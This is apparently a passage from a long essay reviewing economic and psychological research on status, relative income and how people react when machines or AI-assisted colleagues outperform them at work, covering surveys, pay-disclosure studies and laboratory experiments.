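The achievement explanation seems to conflict with Gans's model when a machine exists but nobody uses it. If a lifeguard rescues a child while an equally good lifeguard stands ready to dive in, the rescue makes no difference to whether the child lives, but it is still an achievement. If workers care about achievement, an unused machine should not bother them much, and the loss should come when it takes over the work. If they care about making a difference, they should feel worse as soon as they believe the machine can do the job. Surveying workers at that point and again after the machine takes over could help distinguish the two explanations.

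### Why the desire for status might preserve human work

In Gans's model, employers have a new reason to replace people. Another economic argument suggests that buyers will have a reason to keep them, because buyers want status. Expensive shoes signal wealth because most people can't afford them. If machines could copy any shoe for almost nothing, shoes would no longer signal wealth. People who wanted to show their rank would look for something that machines could not make plentiful. Other people's time is an obvious candidate, since a day has 24 hours however good the machines become. Rivalry between buyers would then create jobs, much as handmade shirts remained a luxury after machines made ordinary shirts cheap.

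*Some Simple Economics of AGI* uses the term "status games economy" for the part of a highly automated economy in which human involvement is part of a product's appeal. Its examples include live theatre, hand-knitted scarves and coffee that a person pours. Slow production, usually a disadvantage, adds to the appeal of these products by keeping supply low. Buyers would also need to know that a person was involved, because a machine could knit an identical scarf. According to the paper, cryptographic records of origin and checks that a human took part would provide that assurance, though the scarf would no longer work as a signal if the checks were easy to fake.

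In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas predicts that spending and jobs will move into what he calls the relational sector as AI makes other goods cheap. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defined this sector as goods and services for which human involvement is part of the value. It includes teachers, nurses and therapists as well as tailors and performers.

Imas's main evidence is what happened when earlier technologies made people richer. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and less than 2% are now. Food became cheaper, but people can eat only so much, so they spent most of their extra income on other things. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, whom Imas cites, attribute more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Rich households already spend disproportionately on in-person dining, entertainment and education.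 Imas thinks comparison with others makes this demand especially hard to satisfy, since a person who wants to stay ahead of the neighbours must spend more whenever the neighbours do.

He also points to Starbucks, which tried to run its cafes with more automation and fewer workers, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. This shows that customers did not want the automated version on offer, but it is weak evidence about status because the company also credited ceramic cups and comfortable seats.

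Imas claims that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, but he does not claim that workers' share of national income will rise or even stay the same. He is less optimistic about poorer countries that have grown by making goods for rich ones.

### Whether the demand would last

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, uses a short formula to show how human work could come to dominate spending:

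u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here u is satisfaction, K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, L is the quantity of human-made goods and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can add at most 10 to satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1, so the model does not assume a strong preference for human-made goods. But the supply of human work is limited, so suppose L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit of each good adds to satisfaction. When K is 1, people spend 9% of their money on human-made goods. When K is 5 they spend 52%, and when K is 10 they spend 99%. Machine-made goods still provide about 94% of the satisfaction at that point, but they are so cheap that people spend hardly any money on them.

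Trammell nevertheless doubts this will happen. The formula assumes that machines keep making more of the same things. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used it to predict that people would eventually have enough horses and cheese and would spend nearly all their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and phones. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6% of American national output. Advanced AI could invent new products much faster than people have, and Trammell expects these products to keep drawing money away from human performers.

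Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. If machines offered good enough entertainment, people might turn down a free ticket to a human performance because it would take up an evening. This objection is stronger for plays than for status symbols such as handmade furniture, which takes up space but can impress visitors while the owner does something else.

He argues, against the status argument in particular, that rich people don't need human work to compete. They can buy natural beaches or historical artefacts, which are also scarce. They can own prestigious businesses, as some already do with sports teams and rocket companies, or compete over who is richer. Once machines can build machines, two people racing to own the most machines could absorb an enormous amount of wealth without employing anyone.

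Imas replies that craftsmen lost ground in a period when most households were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods, and that billionaires today still spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and food. In a comment on the essay, Trammell answers that today's billionaires can choose only among today's products, so we can't infer from their budgets what people will buy after machines have invented better ones. A rich medieval household's spending on musicians would likewise have been a poor guide to an ordinary American's spending now. Trammell's point seems right for the distant future, but it is a weaker objection to Imas's prediction about which sectors will employ people over the next few decades.

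People's standing depends more on the number of respected roles than on workers' share of income. If the economy grew a hundredfold, a 5% share for workers could pay everyone more than they earn today. But Trammell raises the possibility that almost all of it could go to a few star performers. Most people would then have neither that income nor a respected role.

### Whether serving other people's status brings standing

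The desire for status can protect workers' standing as well as their jobs only if buyers value human involvement as such and workers earn respect by providing it. Some experimental evidence supports the claim about buyers. Imas, for example, found that exclusivity raised bids for human-made art prints more than bids for AI-made ones. It is much more doubtful that workers earn respect by providing human involvement.

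A person who hires others to display wealth gains standing among other rich people, but the people hired do not necessarily gain any. Veblen described servants in livery whose visible idleness added to their master's reputation. These servants were in demand because they were human, but the rank still belonged to the master. Collier (2026), in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, accepts that relationships may be what remains for people once machines can do the rest, but worries about this. She argues that before industrialisation people had little sense that work could be dignified or meaningful in itself, so a return to more personal forms of work need not bring dignity.

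*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that people will pay a premium for another human's undivided attention. Selling attention fits badly with the definition of status as voluntary deference, because the worker defers to the customer. The worker would gain status only if customers, or other people who matter to the worker, also looked up to them.

They might do so if the worker had a rare skill. Someone who commissions a suit from a famous tailor wants that particular tailor, who can turn customers away. But if the customer only wants a person to pour the coffee, any person will do, and the fallback, in Gans's terms, is to replace the barista with the next applicant. Rivalry between buyers could therefore keep many people employed while leaving few of them feeling needed.

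A market in human time could even make ranks more visible. If goods were nearly free, people would mostly sell their own hours for money to buy other people's. A singer might buy 20 hours of a waiter's time with one hour of singing, and both would know that exchange rate.

Teachers and nurses have a better claim to respect, because they use skills that people need to help others. These jobs make up much of Imas's relational sector, and they may well survive if parents and patients continue to want humans in them. But a patient who wants a human nurse usually wants comfort and good care rather than status. The jobs most likely to bring standing therefore do not depend on buyers competing for status.

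## Surveys and pay disclosures: how much relative income matters

The models do not specify how much weight people give to others' incomes. Researchers have tried to measure it by asking people to choose between imagined societies, comparing incomes with life satisfaction, and studying what happens when pay becomes public. Their estimates differ widely, partly because the methods measure different things.

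### Choosing between imagined societies

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked American students to choose, for a series of goods, between having more than other people and having more in absolute terms. One question offered a week of holiday when others had none, or two weeks when others had four. Only 20% took the single week, but 48% chose to earn less to be ahead of others. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) reports these figures and adds that the students cared most about relative position in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor. Praise expresses respect, so the result on praise is more directly about standing than the one on income. In a later survey by Solnick and Hemenway, quoted by Overcoming Bias, health and safety were among the things for which relative position mattered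 least.

A single choice shows only whether someone's weight on relative income is above or below some threshold. To measure it more exactly, Alpizar and colleagues gave 325 students at the University of Costa Rica a series of choices. Each student imagined a grandchild and picked the society in which that grandchild would be most content. In society A, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month, about $1,000 at the time, and the average was 360,000. In society B, the average was 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 in the first question to 200,000 in the last. A student who switched to A when the grandchild's income in B fell to about 245,000 was willing to give up at most 18% of the grandchild's income for a society where the average was a third lower, which implies a weight of 0.5.

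These calculations used two formulas. The one based on income ratios is equivalent to the earlier formula for relative income, so its weight is an estimate of g. The mean was 0.45, close to the 0.4 used earlier for illustration. The other formula, based on income differences, gave 0.40.

But few students had a weight near the mean. Some 44% had a weight below 0.125 and 31% had a weight of 1 or more, while only 10% fell between 0.25 and 0.5, where the mean lies. The 31% preferred that their grandchild earn 200,000 colones in society B rather than 300,000 in society A. The grandchild would earn five-sixths of the average in both societies, so someone who cared only about that ratio would have no reason to choose B. A student might still choose it because the gap from the average, in colones, is smaller there, or because choosing B every time saved effort. Alpizar and colleagues suspect that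 some students took such shortcuts, and that others answered so as to see themselves as people who do, or don't, care about status.

The students also made choices about a car, housing, insurance and holidays that the grandchild's employer would provide. The mean weights were 0.55 for cars, 0.56 for housing and 0.41 for both insurance and holidays. This supports Frank's ranking of goods but suggests that the goods differ less than he assumes. The tax he recommends depends heavily on the size of that difference. The correct tax on housing is 34% with these weights, but would be 127% if holidays had no positional value.

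One advantage of this method is that the researchers told students prices were the same in both societies, so those who took the instruction seriously had no reason to fear that richer neighbours would price the grandchild out of seaside land. However, choices about an imaginary grandchild had no real consequences for the students, and the questionnaire made other people's insurance as visible as their cars, which probably exaggerated how much people compare insurance. Law and economics students also cared more about relative income than science students did, so a different mix of students would have given a different mean.

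### Neighbours, rank and life satisfaction

Another method is to ask people how satisfied they are, without mentioning comparison, and then check whether their answers vary with other people's incomes. Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, used interviews with 8,944 American adults living in couples, who rated how happy they were with "things these days" on a seven-point scale. People whose neighbours earned more were less happy. Because the survey followed the same people for six years, Luttmer could rule out that unhappy people had moved to richer areas. He thinks the most likely explanation is that people care about relative consumption, but calls the evidence for this suggestive. High-earning neighbours can also push up local prices, and researchers using this method cannot tell respondents to ignore that effect.

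Lotteries provide a cleaner test, because chance decides which neighbours get richer. *Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) cites a study by Kuhn and colleagues in which people were no less happy after their neighbours won. This is evidence against simple envy of other people's money, but weaker evidence against a concern for standing, because few people admire a neighbour for winning a lottery.

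People who care about relative income might compare themselves with the average or care about their rank. Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, tested this with seven years of data on about 12,000 British adults (86,679 observations). They ranked each person's household income from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. After they controlled for age, health, education, employment and other characteristics, life satisfaction differed by 0.29 standard deviations between the bottom and top ranks. When they included both rank and absolute income, rank still predicted satisfaction and absolute income did not.

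This first result is less informative than it seems because everyone with the same income in the same year also has the same rank in the whole sample. The analysis therefore tests which of two curves better describes how satisfaction rises with income. Together with the other characteristics, rank explained 8.38% of the variation in satisfaction, slightly more than the 8.26% explained when the logarithm of income was used instead.

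Comparing people within smaller groups is a better test. A person on £25,000 might rank high among people under 20 and low among people in their forties. Boyce and colleagues ranked people against others of the same age, the same region, or the same sex and education. In all three cases, rank predicted satisfaction better than either absolute income or the group's average income. People also seemed to compare themselves more with higher earners than with lower earners, since the best-fitting model gave higher earners 1.75 times as much weight.

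The main weakness is that causation may run the other way, with cheerfulness helping people earn more. To address this, the researchers also compared changes in each person's rank with changes in that person's satisfaction over time. The estimated effect of going from the bottom to the top fell to 0.06 standard deviations, about a fifth of the earlier estimate, though it remained statistically significant. Errors in reported income tend to make this kind of estimate too small, so the true effect could well be between the two. Even the larger estimate is modest for a move from the lowest income in the country to the highest.

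### Whether relative income cancels the gains from growth

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that average happiness stays roughly constant as the country gets richer. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. The two findings are consistent if only relative income matters. Boyce and colleagues argue from their own results that growth might not make people happier, because the amount of rank in a society is fixed.

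Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the paradox in 2008, and Card and colleagues cite them for finding that absolute income matters more than relative income. Others doubt that happiness scores from different decades can be compared. According to Alpizar and colleagues, Kjell Arne Brekke and Siddiq Osmani argued that people judge their happiness against a norm that rises with national income. If so, someone who says "very happy" in a rich society would be happier than someone who says it in a poor one, and unchanged scores could hide real improvement.

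Evidence that people care about relative income does not settle the dispute, because growth would be worthless only if they cared about nothing else. The Costa Rican students' mean weight on relative income was 0.45. At that weight, growth would lose almost half its value but still be worth having. Doubling everyone's income is worth 0.38 on the scale used earlier, compared with 0.69 for someone whose income doubles alone.

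The British data also don't show that growth is useless. Boyce and colleagues compared people within the same years and adjusted for differences between years, so they did not measure what happens when a whole country gets richer. In the analysis that followed the same people over time, doubling someone's income without changing their rank had an estimated effect of about 0.014 standard deviations, roughly the same as moving them up a quarter of the ranking. The income estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but that is a weak reason to give up on growth.

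David Friedman, in *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference*, looks at what people do instead of what they say. Someone who moves from a poor country to a rich one usually gains income and loses relative position, and he believes that many more people move in that direction than the other way, though he has no data. If someone on the average income in a poor country triples it by moving to a country where the average is five times as high, the same formula implies that they gain if g is below 0.68 and lose if it is above. Migration is therefore evidence against the view that only relative income matters, but it fits the students' mean of 0.45 quite well. The evidence against that view would be weaker if migrants kept comparing themselves with people at home.

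### When people learn what others earn

In March 2008 a newspaper, the Sacramento Bee, put the salaries of California's public employees in a searchable online database. Card and colleagues emailed a random selection of staff and faculty at three University of California campuses about the database, and surveyed all employees a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19% to almost 50%. Of the new users at the Los Angeles campus, 87% looked up colleagues in their own department.

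Employees paid less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied with their pay and work, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Those paid above the median were no more satisfied than before. The harm was concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

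These averages include many people who received the email but never looked at the site. If the email affected only the people it prompted to look, the effect on them was about 3.6 times as large, or a third of a standard deviation. Looking would probably affect the average employee less, because those who care most about other people's pay were presumably the most likely to look.

Disclosures come closest to isolating the effect of standing because they change what people know without changing what they earn. Salaries, tasks and house prices in Los Angeles were the same the day after the email as the day before. Fear about future income doesn't easily explain the result either, because an employee who learns that colleagues earn more has some reason to expect a raise. Someone who cared only about their own pay should have been pleased.

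Perceived unfairness could also explain the result. An employee who discovers that a colleague earns $8,000 more may feel cheated by the university without feeling any less respected. The satisfaction measure would pick up that feeling because it included a question about whether pay was fair in relation to colleagues. The email also told employees about their colleagues' pay but did nothing to lower their colleagues' opinion of them, so it changed where they thought they ranked, which is only part of standing.

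Only about 20% of employees answered the survey, and those who had received the email were less likely to do so. The response rate was lower by a similar amount in a separate group that had received an email about a site listing only top administrators' pay. This suggests that getting an extra email put people off, rather than what they learned about their colleagues. Even so, people who answer surveys about pay may care unusually strongly about it.

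Norwegian tax records became easy to search online in 2001, so people could look up their neighbours' incomes and knew that their neighbours could look up theirs. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) studied the effect using surveys from 1985 to 2013. The happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29%, and the life satisfaction gap grew by 21%.

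These percentages are proportions of a gap that may itself be small. If the gap in Norway was similar to the British one of 0.29 standard deviations, a 21% increase would be about 0.06 standard deviations. But Norwegians could already guess a good deal about one another's incomes from their houses and jobs, so easier access to tax records would reveal only part of the effect of comparison. A wider gap also doesn't show how much the poor lost and how much the rich gained. The evidence that transparency caused the change is less direct than in California, because the Norwegian records became searchable for the whole country at once, while in California chance decided who received the email.

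### Peers and managers

People react differently to different higher earners. In *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2018) studied 2,060 employees of a large commercial bank in Southeast Asia. They asked employees to guess the average salary of their peers (others in the same position) and of people in a more senior position. They then showed a randomly chosen half of the employees an average based on a sample of real salaries. Some employees were willing to pay several weeks' salary for this information.

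When employees came to believe that their peers earned 10% more than they had thought, they worked 9.4% fewer hours over the next 90 days, according to building entry and exit records. They also sent 4.3% fewer emails, and those in sales sold 7.3% less. When they came to believe that their managers earned 10% more, they worked 1.5% more hours and sent 1.3% more emails. Higher perceived peer pay lowered their satisfaction with their job and pay, but higher perceived manager pay had no detectable effect on either.

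Cullen and Perez-Truglia attribute the effect of managers' pay to ambition. The effect was strongest when the senior position was a few promotions away. Employees who learned that such a position paid well also expected to earn more themselves in five years. Learning about salaries in positions they could not hope to reach had almost no effect.

The estimated effect of peers' pay on hours is imprecise, and the fall in emails was less than half as large, so the true effect on effort may be well below 9.4%. The bank also paid for the research and employed one of the researchers at the time. The contrast between peers and managers is more convincing than any single figure because it appeared in hours, emails and sales.

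Frank thinks local comparisons matter most, while Bosworth and Snower assume that people don't compete for status with those close to them. The bank employees reacted badly to people in the same position, and most of the Californians who visited the salary site looked up their own department. Both results favour Frank, although colleagues in the same job are not necessarily friends.

The right comparison group seems to depend on the occupation. In California, Card and colleagues found the strongest effects on administrative and support staff when they compared them with others in their own department. When they compared faculty with other faculty across the whole campus, those paid above the median became more satisfied. Professors may care more about outranking other professors across the university than about outranking colleagues in their own department. The finding that nobody gains from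 being ahead may therefore depend partly on which group researchers choose.

### How the results apply to AI

These studies are most relevant to reordering among people. In the earlier example, a tool helps three weak translators and pushes another from seventh place to tenth. If income ranks change in the same way, the larger British estimate implies that this translator's life satisfaction falls by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the smaller one implies 0.02. These figures are rough at best, because the British data are on household income and the tool changes the quality of people's work. A translator might mind being the worst in the office much more than being tenth on a pay list.

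In the Californian study, the low-paid lost from the pay disclosure and the high-paid gained nothing, but this doesn't show that reordering people also does harm on balance. Before the disclosure, many employees probably thought they earned about as much as their colleagues, and half of them then found out that they were below the median. A reordering leaves as many people in the lower half as before, and the study did not test whether falling hurts more than rising helps.

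A closer parallel would be a company that used AI to score everyone's work and published the scores. Nobody's work or pay would change, but employees who thought they were average would learn that they were not. The Californian results suggest that publishing the scores would make the lowest-ranked quarter less satisfied and might not make the best performers any more satisfied.

The results from the bank suggest that who moves ahead also matters. A colleague who masters an AI tool and earns a bonus may hurt other employees' morale more than an executive at an AI company whose much larger income is out of reach. If AI eliminated the junior and middle positions that lead to management, managers' pay could also motivate employees less, because they would no longer expect to earn it themselves.

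The studies provide little evidence about machines as rivals, because a machine has no income to compare. They also cannot show whether workers feel less needed or whether other people respect an occupation less.

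## Laboratory experiments: how people react when a machine does better

Researchers can study machines as rivals more directly in a laboratory, where they can have a person compete with a machine and set in advance how well the machine performs.

### Competing with a robot arm

In an early experiment of this kind, *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots* (Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, 2019) had 60 people from a student pool compete with a robot arm for cash. Person and robot each had to count the Gs in strings of 20 characters and put a block in the bin with that number, which was always three, four or five. A correct answer earned a point, and a person who made a mistake had to wait ten seconds before trying again. Each participant played ten two-minute rounds. The prize varied between $0.10 and $3.80, and the robot's speed varied so that it scored from about 5 to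 about 45. People scored 20 on average.

A lottery decided whether the participant won the prize. Someone who tied with the robot had a 50% chance, and each point of difference changed that chance by one percentage point. A person who scored 20 therefore had a 65% chance against a robot that scored 5 and a 25% chance against one that scored 45. One more correct answer added one percentage point in both cases, so people who cared only about their expected winnings had no reason to slow down when the robot was fast.

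People competing against a fast robot might slow down to avoid disappointment. In the model that Kshirsagar and colleagues tested, people measure gains and losses against what they expected. If a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases, one more point in a contest for a $1 prize is worth 1.3 cents when the chance of winning is 65%, but only 0.5 cents when it is 25%. By lowering their chance of winning, a fast robot would discourage such people even if they did not care about rank.

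When the robot's score rose from 5 to 45, people's scores fell by 1.7 points, or about 8%. Their confidence in their ability at the task fell by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. They rated the faster robot as more competent but liked it less, by about 0.6 points out of five. The size of the prize had no detectable effect on effort. This is hard to explain with the disappointment model, because a bigger prize should mean a bigger disappointment. Participants may have cared about winning itself. A robotic voice also read out their chance of winning every five seconds, which may have distracted them from the money.

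The fall in confidence matters most for standing. The counting task never changed, and the fall was almost as large after the researchers adjusted for people's own scores, so people judged their ability partly by the robot's performance. But this was a loss of self-regard. The experiment put little of their standing with others at risk, because the experimenter left the room before the main rounds. Some participants hardly thought of the robot as a rival. One called the arm "just a prop" and described the contest as a counter going up at a steady rate.

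No group in the experiment competed with a human, so it cannot show whether a fast robot discourages people more than a fast person would. Kshirsagar and colleagues compared their result with an earlier experiment by David Gill and Victoria Prowse, in which people competed with each other. Each extra point for the rival lowered people's scores by 0.045 points in that experiment and by 0.043 points against the robot. The figures are close, but the tasks were different and the estimate for human rivals was too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

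### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, compared human and machine rivals by asking people to imagine a company about to replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Among people who imagined this happening to others, 67% preferred human replacements, according to Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*. Among those who imagined losing their own job, only 40% did. A further study found the same reversal in participants' ratings of how sad, angry or frustrated they would feel.

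The whole project consisted of 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019). The researchers found similar reactions among people who had recently lost their jobs. They also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers, as Big Think reported. A third of them expected technology to replace them soon, but still preferred to lose the job to a robot.

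Granulo and colleagues explain the reversal by self-threat, the feeling that an event calls one's competence or worth into question. People compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so losing a job to a robot causes less self-threat. However, it makes them more worried about their economic future, which is understandable because a robot that can do one job can probably do others that need the same skills. Self-threat was consistently stronger than the economic worry, according to Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019), and it mattered more when people thought about their own job than about someone else's.

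Losing a job to a robot hurt people's self-worth less than losing it to a person, but made them more afraid of losing income. These results count against the claim that defeat by a machine is mainly a loss of standing. If that were true, losing a job to a robot should hurt at least as much as losing it to a person. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, concluded that people who lose their jobs to robots need new skills more than help with their self-esteem.

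Other people's opinions might follow the same pattern, though the experiments did not measure them. If a hospital replaces one translator with another, colleagues may suspect that the first was not good enough. They have little reason to think less of any individual translator if the hospital replaces them all with software.

But the experiments show only that a robot causes less self-threat than a person does, and it may still cause a lot. They also poorly measure the loss of a respected role or of being needed. The imaginary worker loses the job and the respect that came with it in both versions of the story, so comparing the two leaves out most of that loss. People may also be poor judges of how they would feel if they actually lost their job to a robot and had to tell their family.

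The experiments also predate AI systems that write and program well. In 2019 many participants probably pictured a machine doing repetitive physical work, and few people feel humiliated that a forklift can lift more than they can. The explanation depends on people not comparing themselves much with machines, but Reich and Teeny's participants did compare their creative ability with generative AI. For a journalist proud of her prose, a machine that writes better than she does might well be more threatening than one that packs boxes faster.

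Wang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China, who were training for work that AI can partly do. The more students compared their abilities with AI's, the more anxious they were that it would replace them, but also the more motivated they were to learn about it. More anxious students tended to see less value in their field and training, while more motivated students tended to see more. The survey cannot show that comparison caused either reaction. The anxiety was also about future jobs, so it is closer to a fear of losing income than to self-threat. The paper cites other work that linked such comparison to a sense of threatened identity, but also to higher self-esteem.

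People therefore probably exempt machines from comparison less than they did in 2019, but that doesn't establish whether a machine is now as threatening as a human rival. One way to test this would be to repeat the scenarios with professional writers or programmers and an AI they know is better than they are.

### Human and computer opponents

If people compare themselves less with machines, they might also care less about contests against them. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of games against human and computer opponents and combined nine of them in a meta-analysis. People's responses were more favourable or more intense with human opponents, by 0.63 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94). At that size, a randomly chosen person playing a human would score higher on these response measures than one playing a computer about two times in three.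 How the opponent played cannot explain all of this difference, because in ten of the 20 studies a computer controlled the opponent even when participants believed they were playing a person.

Ito's meta-analysis measures enjoyment rather than standing. It combines motivation, mood and physical arousal. The largest differences were in arousal and mood, which only two and three studies measured, respectively. The difference in motivation, which eight studies measured, was 0.44. Someone's heart may beat faster against a human opponent because they fear looking stupid or because they enjoy the company. The results are consistent with people minding less when they lose to a machine, but they would look much the same if people just preferred playing with a person. Most of the studies also called the opponent a "computer", and few called it "AI", a term that may suggest a more capable rival.

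The way researchers describe a machine affects how people compete with it. Ferraz and Houf reported an experiment in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (September 2026) in which 1,395 people bid in a live auction against another participant or one of two AI programs. Both players paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the 100-point prize. A player who had bid 95 against a rival's 100 would lose 95 points by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The rival then faced the same choice, so bids could climb well above 100 points. Each pair played 30 rounds.

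Ferraz and Houf varied what people read about their opponent separately from who the opponent was, and told participants nothing false. When participants read only that they faced "an opponent" and that opponent was human, the median price was 56 points. Reading that the opponent was or might be a person raised the price by 6.7 points, while reading that it was or might be an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered it by 8.8 points. Neither "an AI" nor "an AI trained to imitate humans" had a detectable effect. These estimates hold the actual opponent constant. Facing either program lowered the price by a further 9.3 points.

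People therefore seem to have bid less because they expected a very good opponent, not just because they expected a machine. People similarly made less effort against the fast robot arm. Bidding less is not always bad, since lower bids should waste less, as in Frank's spending races. However, both players finished in profit less often when the description mentioned an optimal AI.

The extra bids against a possible human came mainly from players who were already ahead and raised their own bid anyway. They may have wanted to dominate another person or to scare a human rival into giving up, and the bidding data fit either motive. It is also unclear how far players believed the descriptions of their opponents. Of those who read that their opponent was definitely human, 61% guessed afterwards that it had been an AI. The researchers assigned descriptions to whole sessions, some weeks apart, so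 differences between sessions could explain part of the effect. The prize was also small, at 20 pence.

### When a colleague does better with AI

Many people will first notice that a machine can outperform them when a colleague uses one. Self-evaluation maintenance theory, which the psychologist Abraham Tesser developed in the 1980s, predicts that whether another person's success hurts or is welcome depends on how close the two people are and how important the skill is to the one who does worse. Suppose a woman wins a piano competition. If her sister is also a serious pianist, the sister will probably feel worse about her own playing. If the sister is a chemist with no musical ambitions, she can enjoy the success and even feel proud of it. A stranger's victory would affect the sister less either way.

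According to the theory, people try to protect their opinion of themselves. The sister who plays the piano could practise more, spend less time with the winner or decide that piano competitions don't matter. The theory may also help explain why Bosworth and Snower's evidence on comparisons with close others conflicts with how Cullen and Perez-Truglia's bank employees reacted to their peers' pay. Closeness can make another person's success more painful or more pleasant, depending on whether one cares about being good at the same thing.

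A robot is not close to anyone, so its success should hurt less than a colleague's, as Granulo et al. found. The theory seems to predict that being outperformed by a colleague who uses AI would still be painful, because the colleague is close and the skill is important. But participants also felt less self-threat when they imagined losing their job to an employee who relied on AI, according to the Technical University of Munich. They may have attributed part of that employee's ability to the AI.

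Yi Wang (2026), in *Inspired or entitled?*, used Tesser's theory to predict how employees react to a colleague who uses AI. In an experiment, 240 employees of Chinese technology companies imagined a colleague, Xiao Li, who had used AI for an assignment and carefully checked the output. Half read that the finished work was accurate and complete, and the other half read that it failed a quality check. Within each half, some read that they needed Xiao Li's work to do their own, and others read that they and Xiao Li worked separately.

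People who depended on Xiao Li were much more interested in learning from this colleague when the colleague's work was good. Their agreement with statements about asking Xiao Li for advice averaged 5.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 when the work was poor. Among people who worked separately, the averages were 3.4 and 3.2. Good work instead made this second group agree more with statements such as "I honestly feel I'm just more deserving than Xiao Li". Their agreement averaged 4.5 when the work was good and 3.1 when it was poor.

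Yi Wang also followed 360 employees from November 2025 to January 2026. Each employee chose one colleague and rated how well that person performed with AI, and supervisors rated the employees. When employees depended heavily on the colleague, a one-point higher rating of the colleague was associated with a supervisor's rating of the employee about 0.13 points higher, through more requests for advice. When they depended on the colleague very little, it was associated with a supervisor's rating about 0.08 points lower, through feelings of entitlement. Both effects are small, and this part of the research did not use random assignment, so other differences between workplaces could explain them.

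The results on advice suggest how AI could change people's relative standing within a team. Asking for advice is a form of deference, so someone who gets good results from AI may gain standing when colleagues ask how they did it. The results on entitlement look more like the self-protection in Tesser's theory, since people can avoid feeling inferior to a colleague by deciding that they deserve more.

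It is uncertain how much of this has to do with AI. Xiao Li used AI in every version of the story, so people might react the same way to a colleague who did well without it. The work described as good also only met the required standard, and many participants may have thought they could do as well. It is also not obvious that Tesser's theory supports Yi Wang's predictions. People who depend on a colleague benefit from the colleague's success, but they may also feel closer to the colleague, which should make it more painful to do worse than the colleague at a skill they care about.

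### How people judge colleagues who use AI

Most of these experiments measured how people felt about themselves, not what others thought of them. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) studied others' opinions in four experiments with 4,439 participants. Dolan (2025) describes each one in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to say which tool they had used.

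The second experiment confirmed this expectation. Its 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help, and rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than both other groups. In the third, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose whom to hire for a task, knowing that their own pay would depend on the candidate's performance. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who did not use it either, while frequent users tended to choose candidates who used it every day.

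*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), a poster by the same researchers about earlier versions of these experiments, suggests an explanation. AI reduces the effort and ability a task requires, so a good result is weaker evidence that the person has either. A reviewer who sees only the finished work cannot tell how much of it to credit to the person. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers of identical computer code rated an engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found no difference by age or gender.

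Other research suggests that the penalty extends to patients' opinions and to help between colleagues. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. Wu and Jiao (2026), in *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, found that employees gave less help to colleagues who worked with AI because they saw those colleagues as dependent on it.

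These findings complicate the earlier example of ten translators, in which a tool helps the three weakest overtake some of their colleagues. Colleagues who know about the tool may not respect the three more for their better translations. The translators who were overtaken might then lose little standing, at least until employers start to promote people for better translations.

The penalty may not last, however. In the fourth experiment by Reif and colleagues, with 1,006 participants, it disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited AI, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to the work. The penalty also disappears when the people judging use AI frequently, according to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. The researchers had run versions of three of the experiments by 2024, and AI has become much more common at work since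 then. But the penalty for doctors was stronger among younger participants, who are probably more used to AI, so familiarity may not be enough to remove it.

Participants in these experiments were also judging strangers from short descriptions. Jessica Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker if the evaluator already knew the person. Yi Wang expects that as AI use becomes ordinary, colleagues will care less about whether someone uses it and more about how good the resulting work is. If so, skilled users could gain standing, while colleagues who work without AI or use it badly could lose it. Yi Wang cites a 2026 study by He and colleagues in which using AI helped people gain status in their teams under some conditions.

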